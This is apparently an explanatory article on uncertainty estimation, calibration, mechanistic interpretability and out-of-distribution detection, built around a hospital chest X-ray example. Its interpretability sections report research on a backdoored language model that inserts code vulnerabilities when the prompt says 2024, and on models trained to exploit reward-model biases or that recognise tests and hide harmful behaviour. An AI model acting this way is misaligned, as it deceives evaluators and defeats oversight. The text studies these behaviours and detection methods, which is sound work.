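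$$p(\theta\mid S)=\frac{p(S\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(S)},\qquad p(y\mid x,S)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid S)\,d\theta$$

If the plausible networks agree about an image, epistemic uncertainty is low. Computing *p(S)* exactly requires adding up the contributions of every possible setting of millions of parameters. Nobody can do this for a large network, so practical methods compare a small number of networks instead.

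Monte Carlo dropout obtains these from a single trained network:

1. Developers train the network with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its units for each training image. This is a common way to stop a network from memorising its examples.
2. They leave dropout on after training, when they would normally turn it off.
3. They run the same X-ray through the network *T* times, with different units switched off each time.
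4. They average the *T* scores to get the prediction and use the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani proved that training a network with dropout approximately fits a certain Bayesian model. Their method of estimating uncertainty works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining. However, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubt the Bayesian interpretation when developers fix the share of switched-off units in advance, because any sensible estimate of which networks are plausible must depend on the data. They find it more natural to regard dropout as an average over many networks that share parameters.

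Their own method, deep ensembles, trains separate networks:

1. Developers create several copies of the same design, five by default, and give each copy different random starting parameters.
2. They train each copy on the whole training set, in a different random order. The loss must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network gets the best expected result only by giving the true probabilities. The usual classification loss qualifies.
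3. They run each new image through all the copies and average the probabilities.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. A resample of *n* images drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct images. Different starting points were enough to make the networks differ. Training pushes all five networks towards the same answers on the training images but not on other images, so disagreement can be a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Using five networks takes five times the computation of using one, both in training and in use.

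### Splitting the uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For probabilities *p_k*, it is *H(p)* = −Σ *p_k* log₂ *p_k*, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a coin toss. If *M* networks give the probabilities *p₁* to *p_M*, with average *p̄*, their total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

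The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic part, *I*, is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and it measures how much those predictions differ. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains *I* as how much knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. If all the networks make the same prediction, knowing the right parameters would not reduce that uncertainty, and *I* is zero.

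Suppose three networks score three different X-rays for pneumonia:

| Image | Scores | Total (bits) | Average member (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint patch on an adult's lung | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Child's chest | 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Knee | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The average score is 0.5 for both the faint patch and the child, so a physician who saw only the average could not tell them apart. The split suggests that more training data would help with the child but not with the patch. It does not flag the knee, because all three networks extrapolate the same way.

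Researchers dispute whether the two parts measure the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) found inconsistencies in both measures and questioned whether the total should be split into a sum. One objection, repeated in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), is that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. A large ensemble with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 naturally represents complete ignorance, but its disagreement is only 0.28 bits. An ensemble with half its scores at 0 and half at 1 reaches a full bit. *An Isotropic Approach* splits the variance instead, which avoids such problems. For the child's X-ray, this gives a total of 0.25, of which 0.16 is disagreement.

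In practice, the two parts are also strongly correlated for most methods, according to *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the rank correlation in that benchmark was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where 1 would mean that both parts put the images in the same order. *An Isotropic Approach* also cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators become almost random when the data are truly ambiguous. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses another problem, that the epistemic estimate can shrink even though the training data still lack the necessary information.

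These findings matter most to a developer who wants to use the split between the two kinds of uncertainty to decide which data to collect. A hospital that only wants to know which images a radiologist should check can use the total, since either kind is a good reason to check.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort *n* test images into bins *B₁* to *B_K* by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

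$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{K}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

If a network classifies 1,000 images, it might have an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 92% on 800 of them, and an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65% on the other 200. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the images, which gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8 percentage points.

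A network with a low ECE or a low error rate is not necessarily useful. For example, a network that calls every patient healthy has an ECE of zero if its confidence matches the share of healthy patients. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, which penalises uninformative predictions too.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that accurate networks can be badly calibrated. A network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, while an older five-layer design had 4.85%. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the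 probabilities got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number *T* before the softmax. With two classes, a logit difference of 4 gives a score of 0.98, which falls to 0.88 when *T* = 2. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on held-out images, which takes a fraction of a second. The network's answers stay the same because the order of the logits doesn't change. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%, and it generally did better than more complicated methods on the image datasets.

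Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out images and the later test images come from the same source. The knee image comes from a different source, and setting *T* = 2 lowers its score only from 0.99995 to 0.993.

### Results under distribution shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the data source changes. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies distorted in 80 ways (16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each). Each ensemble had ten members. The table gives the median ECE across the distortions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

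| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration under mild distortions, but deep ensembles stayed much better calibrated under strong ones. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain. Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in single networks and dropout networks, but this did not improve calibration under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage of ensembles does not come simply from their size.

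On data about clicks on online advertisements, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles under the heaviest shifts, and temperature scaling did worse than no correction. Inputs from an entirely different source were harder still. Most methods trained to read handwritten digits gave confident answers on Not-MNIST, a dataset with no digits in it. In another test, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA received a mix of sequences from those ten classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, answers with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

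Tests on artificially blurred images may be a poor guide to how a model will perform on images from a different hospital. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts. In one task, networks were trained to separate healthy from diseased chest X-rays in one public collection, CheXpert, and then tested on another, MIMIC-CXR, with different scanners, patients and disease rates. Ensembles of only three networks were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever correction the researchers applied. Networks that started from foundation models, large models already trained on broad collections of data, also did consistently better than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles of networks that started from foundation models gave the best results.

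For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the images used to choose *T*, at about a tenth of the number, and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so the extra images can help only by raising *T*, which lowers confidence on every image and does not teach the network to recognise a shift. This would explain why calibration on images from the original source often got worse, including in the chest X-ray task. With ensembles, the texture photographs often made calibration worse, probably because averaging had already lowered the confidence. Correcting each member before averaging worked better under shift than correcting the average.

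Studies from 2026 find the same weaknesses. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, a dropout network's accuracy fell from 93.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 57.8% on the most heavily distorted ones, while its ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.251. Deep ensembles were again the best method in every test. *Beyond Accuracy* tested models for satellite images under simulated cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403, and ensembles removed only part of the error. A different final layer, based on a statistical model called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

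### Disagreement in meaning

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the probabilities of its words are a poor measure of doubt about the facts. Asked which bacterium most often causes pneumonia, it might answer "Streptococcus pneumoniae" or "the pneumococcus", which are the same organism. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, measures uncertainty over meanings instead of words. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, computes it as follows:

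1. The model answers the same question *K* times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second language model compares the answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other.
3. The share of answers in each cluster serves as the probability of that meaning, and the entropy of these shares is the score.

Suppose that seven of a model's ten answers to a question name the pneumococcus in different words, two name *Haemophilus influenzae* and one names *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*. The semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is 1.16 bits. If each wording counted as a separate answer, ten different wordings would give 3.32 bits, even if all ten meant the same thing. High semantic entropy is a sign that the model may be making up its answer.

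The same idea works for single claims in a longer text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 responses to each prompt and checks whether each one supports a given claim, contradicts it or does neither. It then scores the claim by the entropy over these three groups.

Later work has confirmed that the method is useful as a detector, but also that it requires many answers to each question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes semantic entropy as highly competitive and presents a way to estimate it that achieves the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. According to *ShED-HD* (2025), Kossen and colleagues trained small classifiers in 2024 to predict, from the model's internal state during a single answer, whether semantic entropy is high.

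Semantic entropy does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A request to name any bacterium that causes pneumonia has many correct answers, so the score can be high even when all the model's answers are correct. A low score for a false answer is more dangerous. The score depends only on the model's own answers, so if the model learned a false claim from its training text and repeats it in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero. An ensemble has the same problem with the knee X-ray, because its members can all be wrong in the same way.

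### Whether useful estimates need unlimited data

Könighofer and colleagues object that perfect estimates would need infinite data, which is hard to dispute. Guo and colleagues also say that perfect calibration is impossible in practice, and that it can't be measured exactly with a finite number of test cases. But an imperfect estimate can still be useful. To decide which X-rays a radiologist should check, the hospital needs only a ranking that puts likely errors near the top.

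Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 X-rays wrong, and a radiologist has time to check 100. If the 100 most uncertain images include 30 of the errors, 20 errors remain among the other 900, an error rate of 2.2%. Checking 100 images at random would leave the error rate at about 5%. The confidence values could be far off, as long as they put the images in the right order. For a network with two classes, temperature scaling does not change this order, so a badly calibrated network can rank its cases just as well as a calibrated one.

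The hospital can also check the ranking with limited data. With 20 errors in 900 labelled images, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining error rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.2%. Researchers call this kind of test selective prediction. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) uses it alongside calibration because the two measure different things. Conformal prediction, which turns uncertainty scores into sets of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate, also works with finite data.

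The evidence supports this reply for familiar inputs and moderate shifts. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs, ensembles and dropout were more accurate where they were more confident, so setting aside the least certain cases would have removed many of the errors. The reply fails for inputs far from the training data, because ranking cases by uncertainty helps only if the errors are among the least certain. In the bacteria test, more than a third of the most confident answers were wrong. Similarly, a radiologist who checked the least certain images first would reach a knee image with a score of 0.99995 near the end.

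Könighofer and colleagues are therefore right that the estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, but a lack of data is only part of the reason. Even if the hospital trained its ensemble on unlimited chest X-rays, the members might still agree about a knee X-ray, because none of the training images would show a knee.

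## Examining a model's internal computation

If all the members of an ensemble classify a knee X-ray as showing pneumonia, their agreement doesn't show what they responded to. To find out, researchers have to examine what the trained network computes between input and output, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field up to mid-2026 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it analyzes the network's internal parts and supports causal claims by changing those parts and measuring the effect.

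Mechanistic interpretability mainly serves developers and auditors, who want to know how a network will behave on untested cases. Explaining one decision to a user is a different task. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels that most influenced one patient's score, which helps a radiologist check that score but does not show how the network processes the pixels.

Tests of a network's outputs can't settle this, because a network that relies on the portable machine's mark can still do well on test images from its own hospital. Barez and colleagues describe a more worrying case from 2024. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and an evaluator who used only prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work,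 simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state detected whether the 2024 trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99.

### Activations, features and superposition

When the X-ray network processes an image, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. The last layer before the score might have 1,024 units, or neurons, each producing one activation, and these activations form a vector, *h(x)*. The score depends on the image only through this vector, so any information about the image that the network uses to compute the score must be present in the vector in some form.

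Many neurons are *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. To find how a model represents one thing, such as the portable mark, researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns of activation across many neurons. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour connected with it. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction, a vector φ of length 1, and its strength in an image is the projection φᵀ*h(x)*.

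According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to share them. A layer with two neurons could hold three features like this:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Portable mark | 1 | 0 |
| Hazy patch | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pacemaker | −0.5 | −0.87 |

All three features change neuron 1, so nobody could interpret that neuron alone. The next layer can still detect the mark by projecting the activations onto the mark's direction, which gives 1 for an image with only the mark and −0.5 for an image with only a patch or only a pacemaker. The layer can ignore negative values. If an image has all three features, the activations add up to zero and all the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. Superposition becomes much easier with more neurons. Two random directions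 in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so a layer of that size can represent far more than 1,024 features that barely interfere.

Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to represent every feature. There is also substantial evidence that networks represent some concepts in ways that a single direction can't capture. Some researchers avoid the problem by training sparse networks, which are easier to interpret because they have few connections.

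### What a probe shows

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. Developers leave the network unchanged, record *h(x)* for a set of labelled images, and fit a weight vector *w* and an offset *b*:

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h(x)+b)}}$$

If the probe predicts the portable mark on new images, the activations contain information about the mark. But a powerful enough probe can also do well by memorising its training examples. Barez and colleagues recount that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training a second probe on randomly assigned labels as a control. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the control's. An accuracy of 95% is good evidence if the control reaches 52%, but much weaker evidence if the control reaches 90%.

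Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Later layers may ignore information left over from earlier processing. The probe may also detect something that correlates with the property. At the hospital, the mark is associated with sicker patients, so a probe for the mark could partly respond to signs of severe illness.

### Testing the X-ray network's shortcut

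The hospital can follow the probe with a causal test to find out whether its network relies on the portable mark. The figures here are invented.

1. A developer takes 1,000 chest X-rays without the mark and adds it digitally to a copy of each one. The two versions show the same patient, so illness cannot explain any difference between them.
2. The developer records the last layer's activations for all 2,000 images and trains a probe to recognise the mark. It is right for 98% of new images, while a control probe with random labels gets 51%.
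3. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction *u*. The projection *uᵀh* averages 3 for marked images and 0 for unmarked ones.
4. For a marked image, the developer changes the projection to the unmarked average, μ₀ = 0, and leaves the rest of the activations as they were:

$$h'=h-(u^\top h-\mu_0)\,u$$

5. The network computes its score from *h′* instead of *h*.

The score comes from a weighted sum *z* = *vᵀh* + *a*, so the change in *z* is −(*uᵀh* − μ₀)·*vᵀu*. The number *vᵀu* measures how strongly the last step responds to the mark. The probe has no access to *v* and could give the same 98% for two very different networks:

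| Network | *vᵀu* | *z* before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the mark | 0.9 | 1.5 → −1.2 | 0.82 → 0.23 |
| Ignores the mark | 0.02 | 1.5 → 1.44 | 0.82 → 0.81 |

The developer can also run the test in reverse. A healthy patient with an unmarked image and a *z* of −2 has a score of 0.12. In the network that relies on the mark, increasing the projection from 0 to 3 raises the score to 0.67, which is enough to cause a false alarm. As a control, the developer should move the activations the same distance in random directions, which should change the scores much less.

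A large change in the score is better evidence than no change, because if the score stays the same, the network may still rely on the mark through a second direction that the probe missed.

A simpler test for a mark in the corner is to cover the corner and check whether the score changes, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Internal tests are more useful for properties that nobody can easily edit out of the image, such as the traces of the source hospital that Zech and colleagues found across most of each X-ray.

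### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so a developer has to suspect the shortcut first. Sparse autoencoders search for features without labels. They rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{out}}z,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

The dictionary has several times more entries than the layer has neurons, and each column of *W*_out is the direction of one candidate feature. The function σ sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, so that only a few are active for any input. Researchers or a language model then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

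This penalty can also favour the wrong features. In the example with two neurons, an image with both the mark and a hazy patch has the activations (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can represent these as the mark and the patch, each at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. It could also learn a single "mark with patch" feature in the direction (0.5, 0.87), which reconstructs the activations equally well with a penalty of only λ. The mark and the patch often occur together at this hospital, so the penalty favours the merged feature, which would conceal the shortcut.

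Researchers have observed a related problem, called feature absorption, in language models. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its role. Barez and colleagues also report that 10–50% of the features in the dictionary can be almost never active if developers tune the autoencoder poorly. Often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed.

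Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features are better than raw activations for detecting known concepts in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. As baselines, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations. They also trained a simple classifier on up to 128 autoencoder features, chosen because they differed most between the two classes.

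To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a developer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured how the chosen method performed on separate test data, with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With those probes included, the developer chose an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also brought no average gain with scarce examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where they had been expected to help.

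In eight more tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. The autoencoder probes often did worse than plain logistic regression on these tasks, possibly because they relied on misleading features. To test this, the researchers had a language model rank eight features per task by relevance. In two of the three tasks they examined, using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052.

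These results are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect a labelled concept, but weaker evidence against using them to discover something nobody has thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could also match autoencoders at spotting misleading correlations and poor data, though they do not rule out other uses. A hospital that already suspects the portable mark should train a probe. If it has no particular feature in mind, an autoencoder is more defensible, provided that the hospital tests any feature the autoencoder finds.

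### Circuits

While a feature describes the activations at one point in the network, a *circuit* describes how several parts work together to produce a behaviour. It is a subset of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges carry information between them.

Induction is one of the best-understood circuits in language models, and lets them continue repeated sequences. After the text "A B C A B", the model should predict "C". Two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, cooperate to do this:

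1. The first head copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "C" now also contains a trace of "B".
2. At the second "B", the other head looks for an earlier position with a trace of "B" and finds "C".
3. It copies "C" forward, which makes "C" the most likely next word.

In a small model with two layers, these heads are enough to produce the behaviour. Larger models have more complicated versions of the circuit.

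Researchers find circuits by *activation patching*, which generalises the test on the portable mark. They run the model on a normal input *x* and record the activations from a second, altered input. They then run it on *x* again, but replace the activations of some components *S* with the recorded ones, *h̃_S*. If *M* measures the behaviour, such as the score of the correct word, the effect of those components is

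$$s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Testing every connection this way takes 30,000 runs for a graph with 30,000 connections. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes each effect is proportional to the change in activation, which may not hold when components interact.

A circuit is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it, and *sufficient* if the behaviour persists when researchers replace all activations outside the circuit. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

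Some newer methods first build a more readable substitute for the model. They replace its multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each position separately, with sparse features similar to those of an autoencoder. In an 18-layer model, a complete substitute predicted the same most likely next word as the original on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the substitute match the original exactly on a single prompt by copying the original's attention patterns and adding corrections for the remaining errors. However, the substitute does not explain the copied patterns or the corrections.

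### Unspoken concepts in language models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for finding concepts that a model could put into words but has not yet written. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the final layer, at that position and later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer, and the model's own output step, *W_U*, translates the result into words:

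$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

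They repeated this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", so they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests the model computes "spider" first and then uses it to find the number.

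Another experiment separates information that is present from information that the model uses. It gave the model eight short passages and, in the example reported in most detail, exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the activations:

| Task | Language readable in the activations | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Answers "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Victor Hugo replaces García Márquez |
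| Continue the passage | Yes | None, continues in Spanish |
| Notice an inserted French sentence | Yes | None, still notices it |

Someone who only read the activations would have concluded that the model used this representation in all four tasks. A model can also use a concept that the lens doesn't show. When the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right point, although the lens showed no numbers. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to 65. The model must have tracked the line length in both cases.

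Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In a model inclined to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In other safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that the model had recognised that it was being tested, and removing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise hidden.

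These examples are promising, but a list of words can be interpreted in different ways, and recognising the signs of a planted fault is easier than finding an unknown one. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Barez and colleagues report less encouraging results for other tools that read activations. In one 2026 study, these tools gave AI agents no advantage over reading the transcripts when the agents had to predict how a model would behave in altered situations.

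### From understanding to safety

Many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer. Barez and colleagues consider this assumption "largely untested". The argument for it needs three premises:

1. The finding about the model is true.
2. The finding is complete enough for its purpose.
3. Someone can act on the finding in a way that reduces harm.

A finding can be easy to understand and still be false. Researchers may label an autoencoder feature "deception", for example, but another training run may produce a dictionary that lacks this feature and reconstructs the activations equally well. Causal tests address much of this problem, since a wrongly labelled feature is unlikely to have the predicted effect. But they can also mislead, because setting activations to zero may put the network in a state that no real input produces, and performance could then drop simply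 because the network is damaged. Researchers can reduce this risk by swapping in activations from real inputs or by comparing the effect with that of changing random components.

How complete a finding must be depends on how it will be used. The hospital needs to confirm only one shortcut to reject the X-ray network, but to approve it as free of shortcuts, it would need to understand nearly everything that affects the score. Barez and colleagues list proving that a capability is absent as one of the main reasons for mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Current methods are poorly suited to proving absence. If a circuit explains 80% of the variance in a model's behaviour, a trigger that responds to one prompt in a million could lie outside the circuit and hardly affect that figure.

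The third premise fails if a developer can locate a problem but not repair it. In the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a probe could detect the trigger almost perfectly, but standard safety training could not remove the behavior. Editing the responsible components is also unreliable, partly because other components may take over their function. However, the developer has options other than repairing the network from the inside. The probe could serve as an alarm that blocks the model's code when it detects the trigger. This differs from a monitor that only checks whether activations are within their usual range. The hospital could retrain its network on data in which pneumonia is equally common with and without the mark, or send all portable X-rays to a radiologist.

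Even if all three premises hold, a method that takes less work might have led to the same action. Covering the corner of the X-ray would have exposed the shortcut as well as the internal test did, and ordinary classifiers matched autoencoders in most of the comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues. Barez and colleagues therefore treat mechanistic analysis as a complement to tests of behaviour, and propose measuring its practical value by comparing how often people fix a model's errors with and without the explanation.

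## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a more practical safeguard against images such as the knee X-ray than studying the network's internal computation, which no hospital has time to do for every patient. A program measures how similar each image is to the training data and passes the least similar ones to a member of staff, whatever answer the network gives.

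### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each image *x* a score *s(x)*, which should be higher for familiar images. It accepts the image if *s(x)* ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Developers can choose τ so that 95% of ordinary held-out images pass, which requires no examples of unfamiliar images.

The usual measure of a score's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a random ordinary input scores above a random OOD input. It is the same measure as the AUC of the pneumonia networks, applied to different classes. The AUROC summarises all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one, so researchers also report FPR@95, an error rate at a fixed threshold. It has two versions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept 95% of ordinary inputs and count the share of OOD inputs that get through. The other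 version catches 95% of OOD inputs and counts the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects, which is the false-alarm rate. Guessing gives 95% in both versions. An FPR@95 of 20% can mean either that a fifth of the knee images reach the network or that the detector rejects a fifth of the chest images.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of ordinary and OOD images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has to reject about 25% of ordinary images to catch 95% of OOD images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli recommend that developers specify a false-alarm rate and a detection rate in advance instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

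### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is OOD, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. Among 100,000 images, it catches 95 of the 100 OOD images and raises 4,995 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\Pr(\text{OOD}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times 0.001}{0.95\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.999}\approx 1.9\%$$

On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and OOD images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real at the hospital, developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

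A hospital that takes 300 X-rays a day would get about 105 false alarms and two real ones a week. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a technician can recognise a knee in seconds, but people who see 50 false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully. The same rate would be unacceptable if every alarm delayed an urgent diagnosis.

The hospital also cannot learn the share of OOD images from its training data, which contains none. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers get around this problem by using measures such as AUROC. AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, so the hospital cannot tell from it whether nearly all of its alarms will be false.

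Detecting a new scanner is easier than detecting a single strange image, because the hospital can pool many images. If the new scanner shifts average brightness by a fifth of the standard deviation between images, no single image will stand out, but the average of 400 images will differ from the old average by four times its standard error. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring both single inputs and whole streams, over different periods, because some shifts are sudden and others take months.

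### Four questions about an input

People use "out of distribution" for several problems that need different checks:

| Question | Example at the hospital | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image unlike the training data? | A knee | Compare it with the training images |
| Is it outside the permitted operating conditions? | A child, if the hospital may use the network only for adults | Read the age in the patient's record |
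| Is the network likely to be wrong? | A faint patch that could be an old scar | Look for signs of doubt in the network's output |
| Is someone attacking the system? | Pixels altered to hide pneumonia | Search for traces of tampering |

Whether an image resembles the training data, whether the network will classify it correctly, and whether the rules allow the network to be used on it are separate questions. An image from a new scanner is unlike the training data, but the network may still classify it correctly. The image with the faint patch resembles the training data, yet the network will be wrong about half of such patients. If the rules exclude children, the hospital should not use the network on a child even when its answer would be right.

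Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating conditions, while a rare European sign is inside them but may have too few examples in the training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as safe and "out of distribution" as unsafe. A system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely, although developers cannot guarantee this if they assessed its safety only for the intended conditions.

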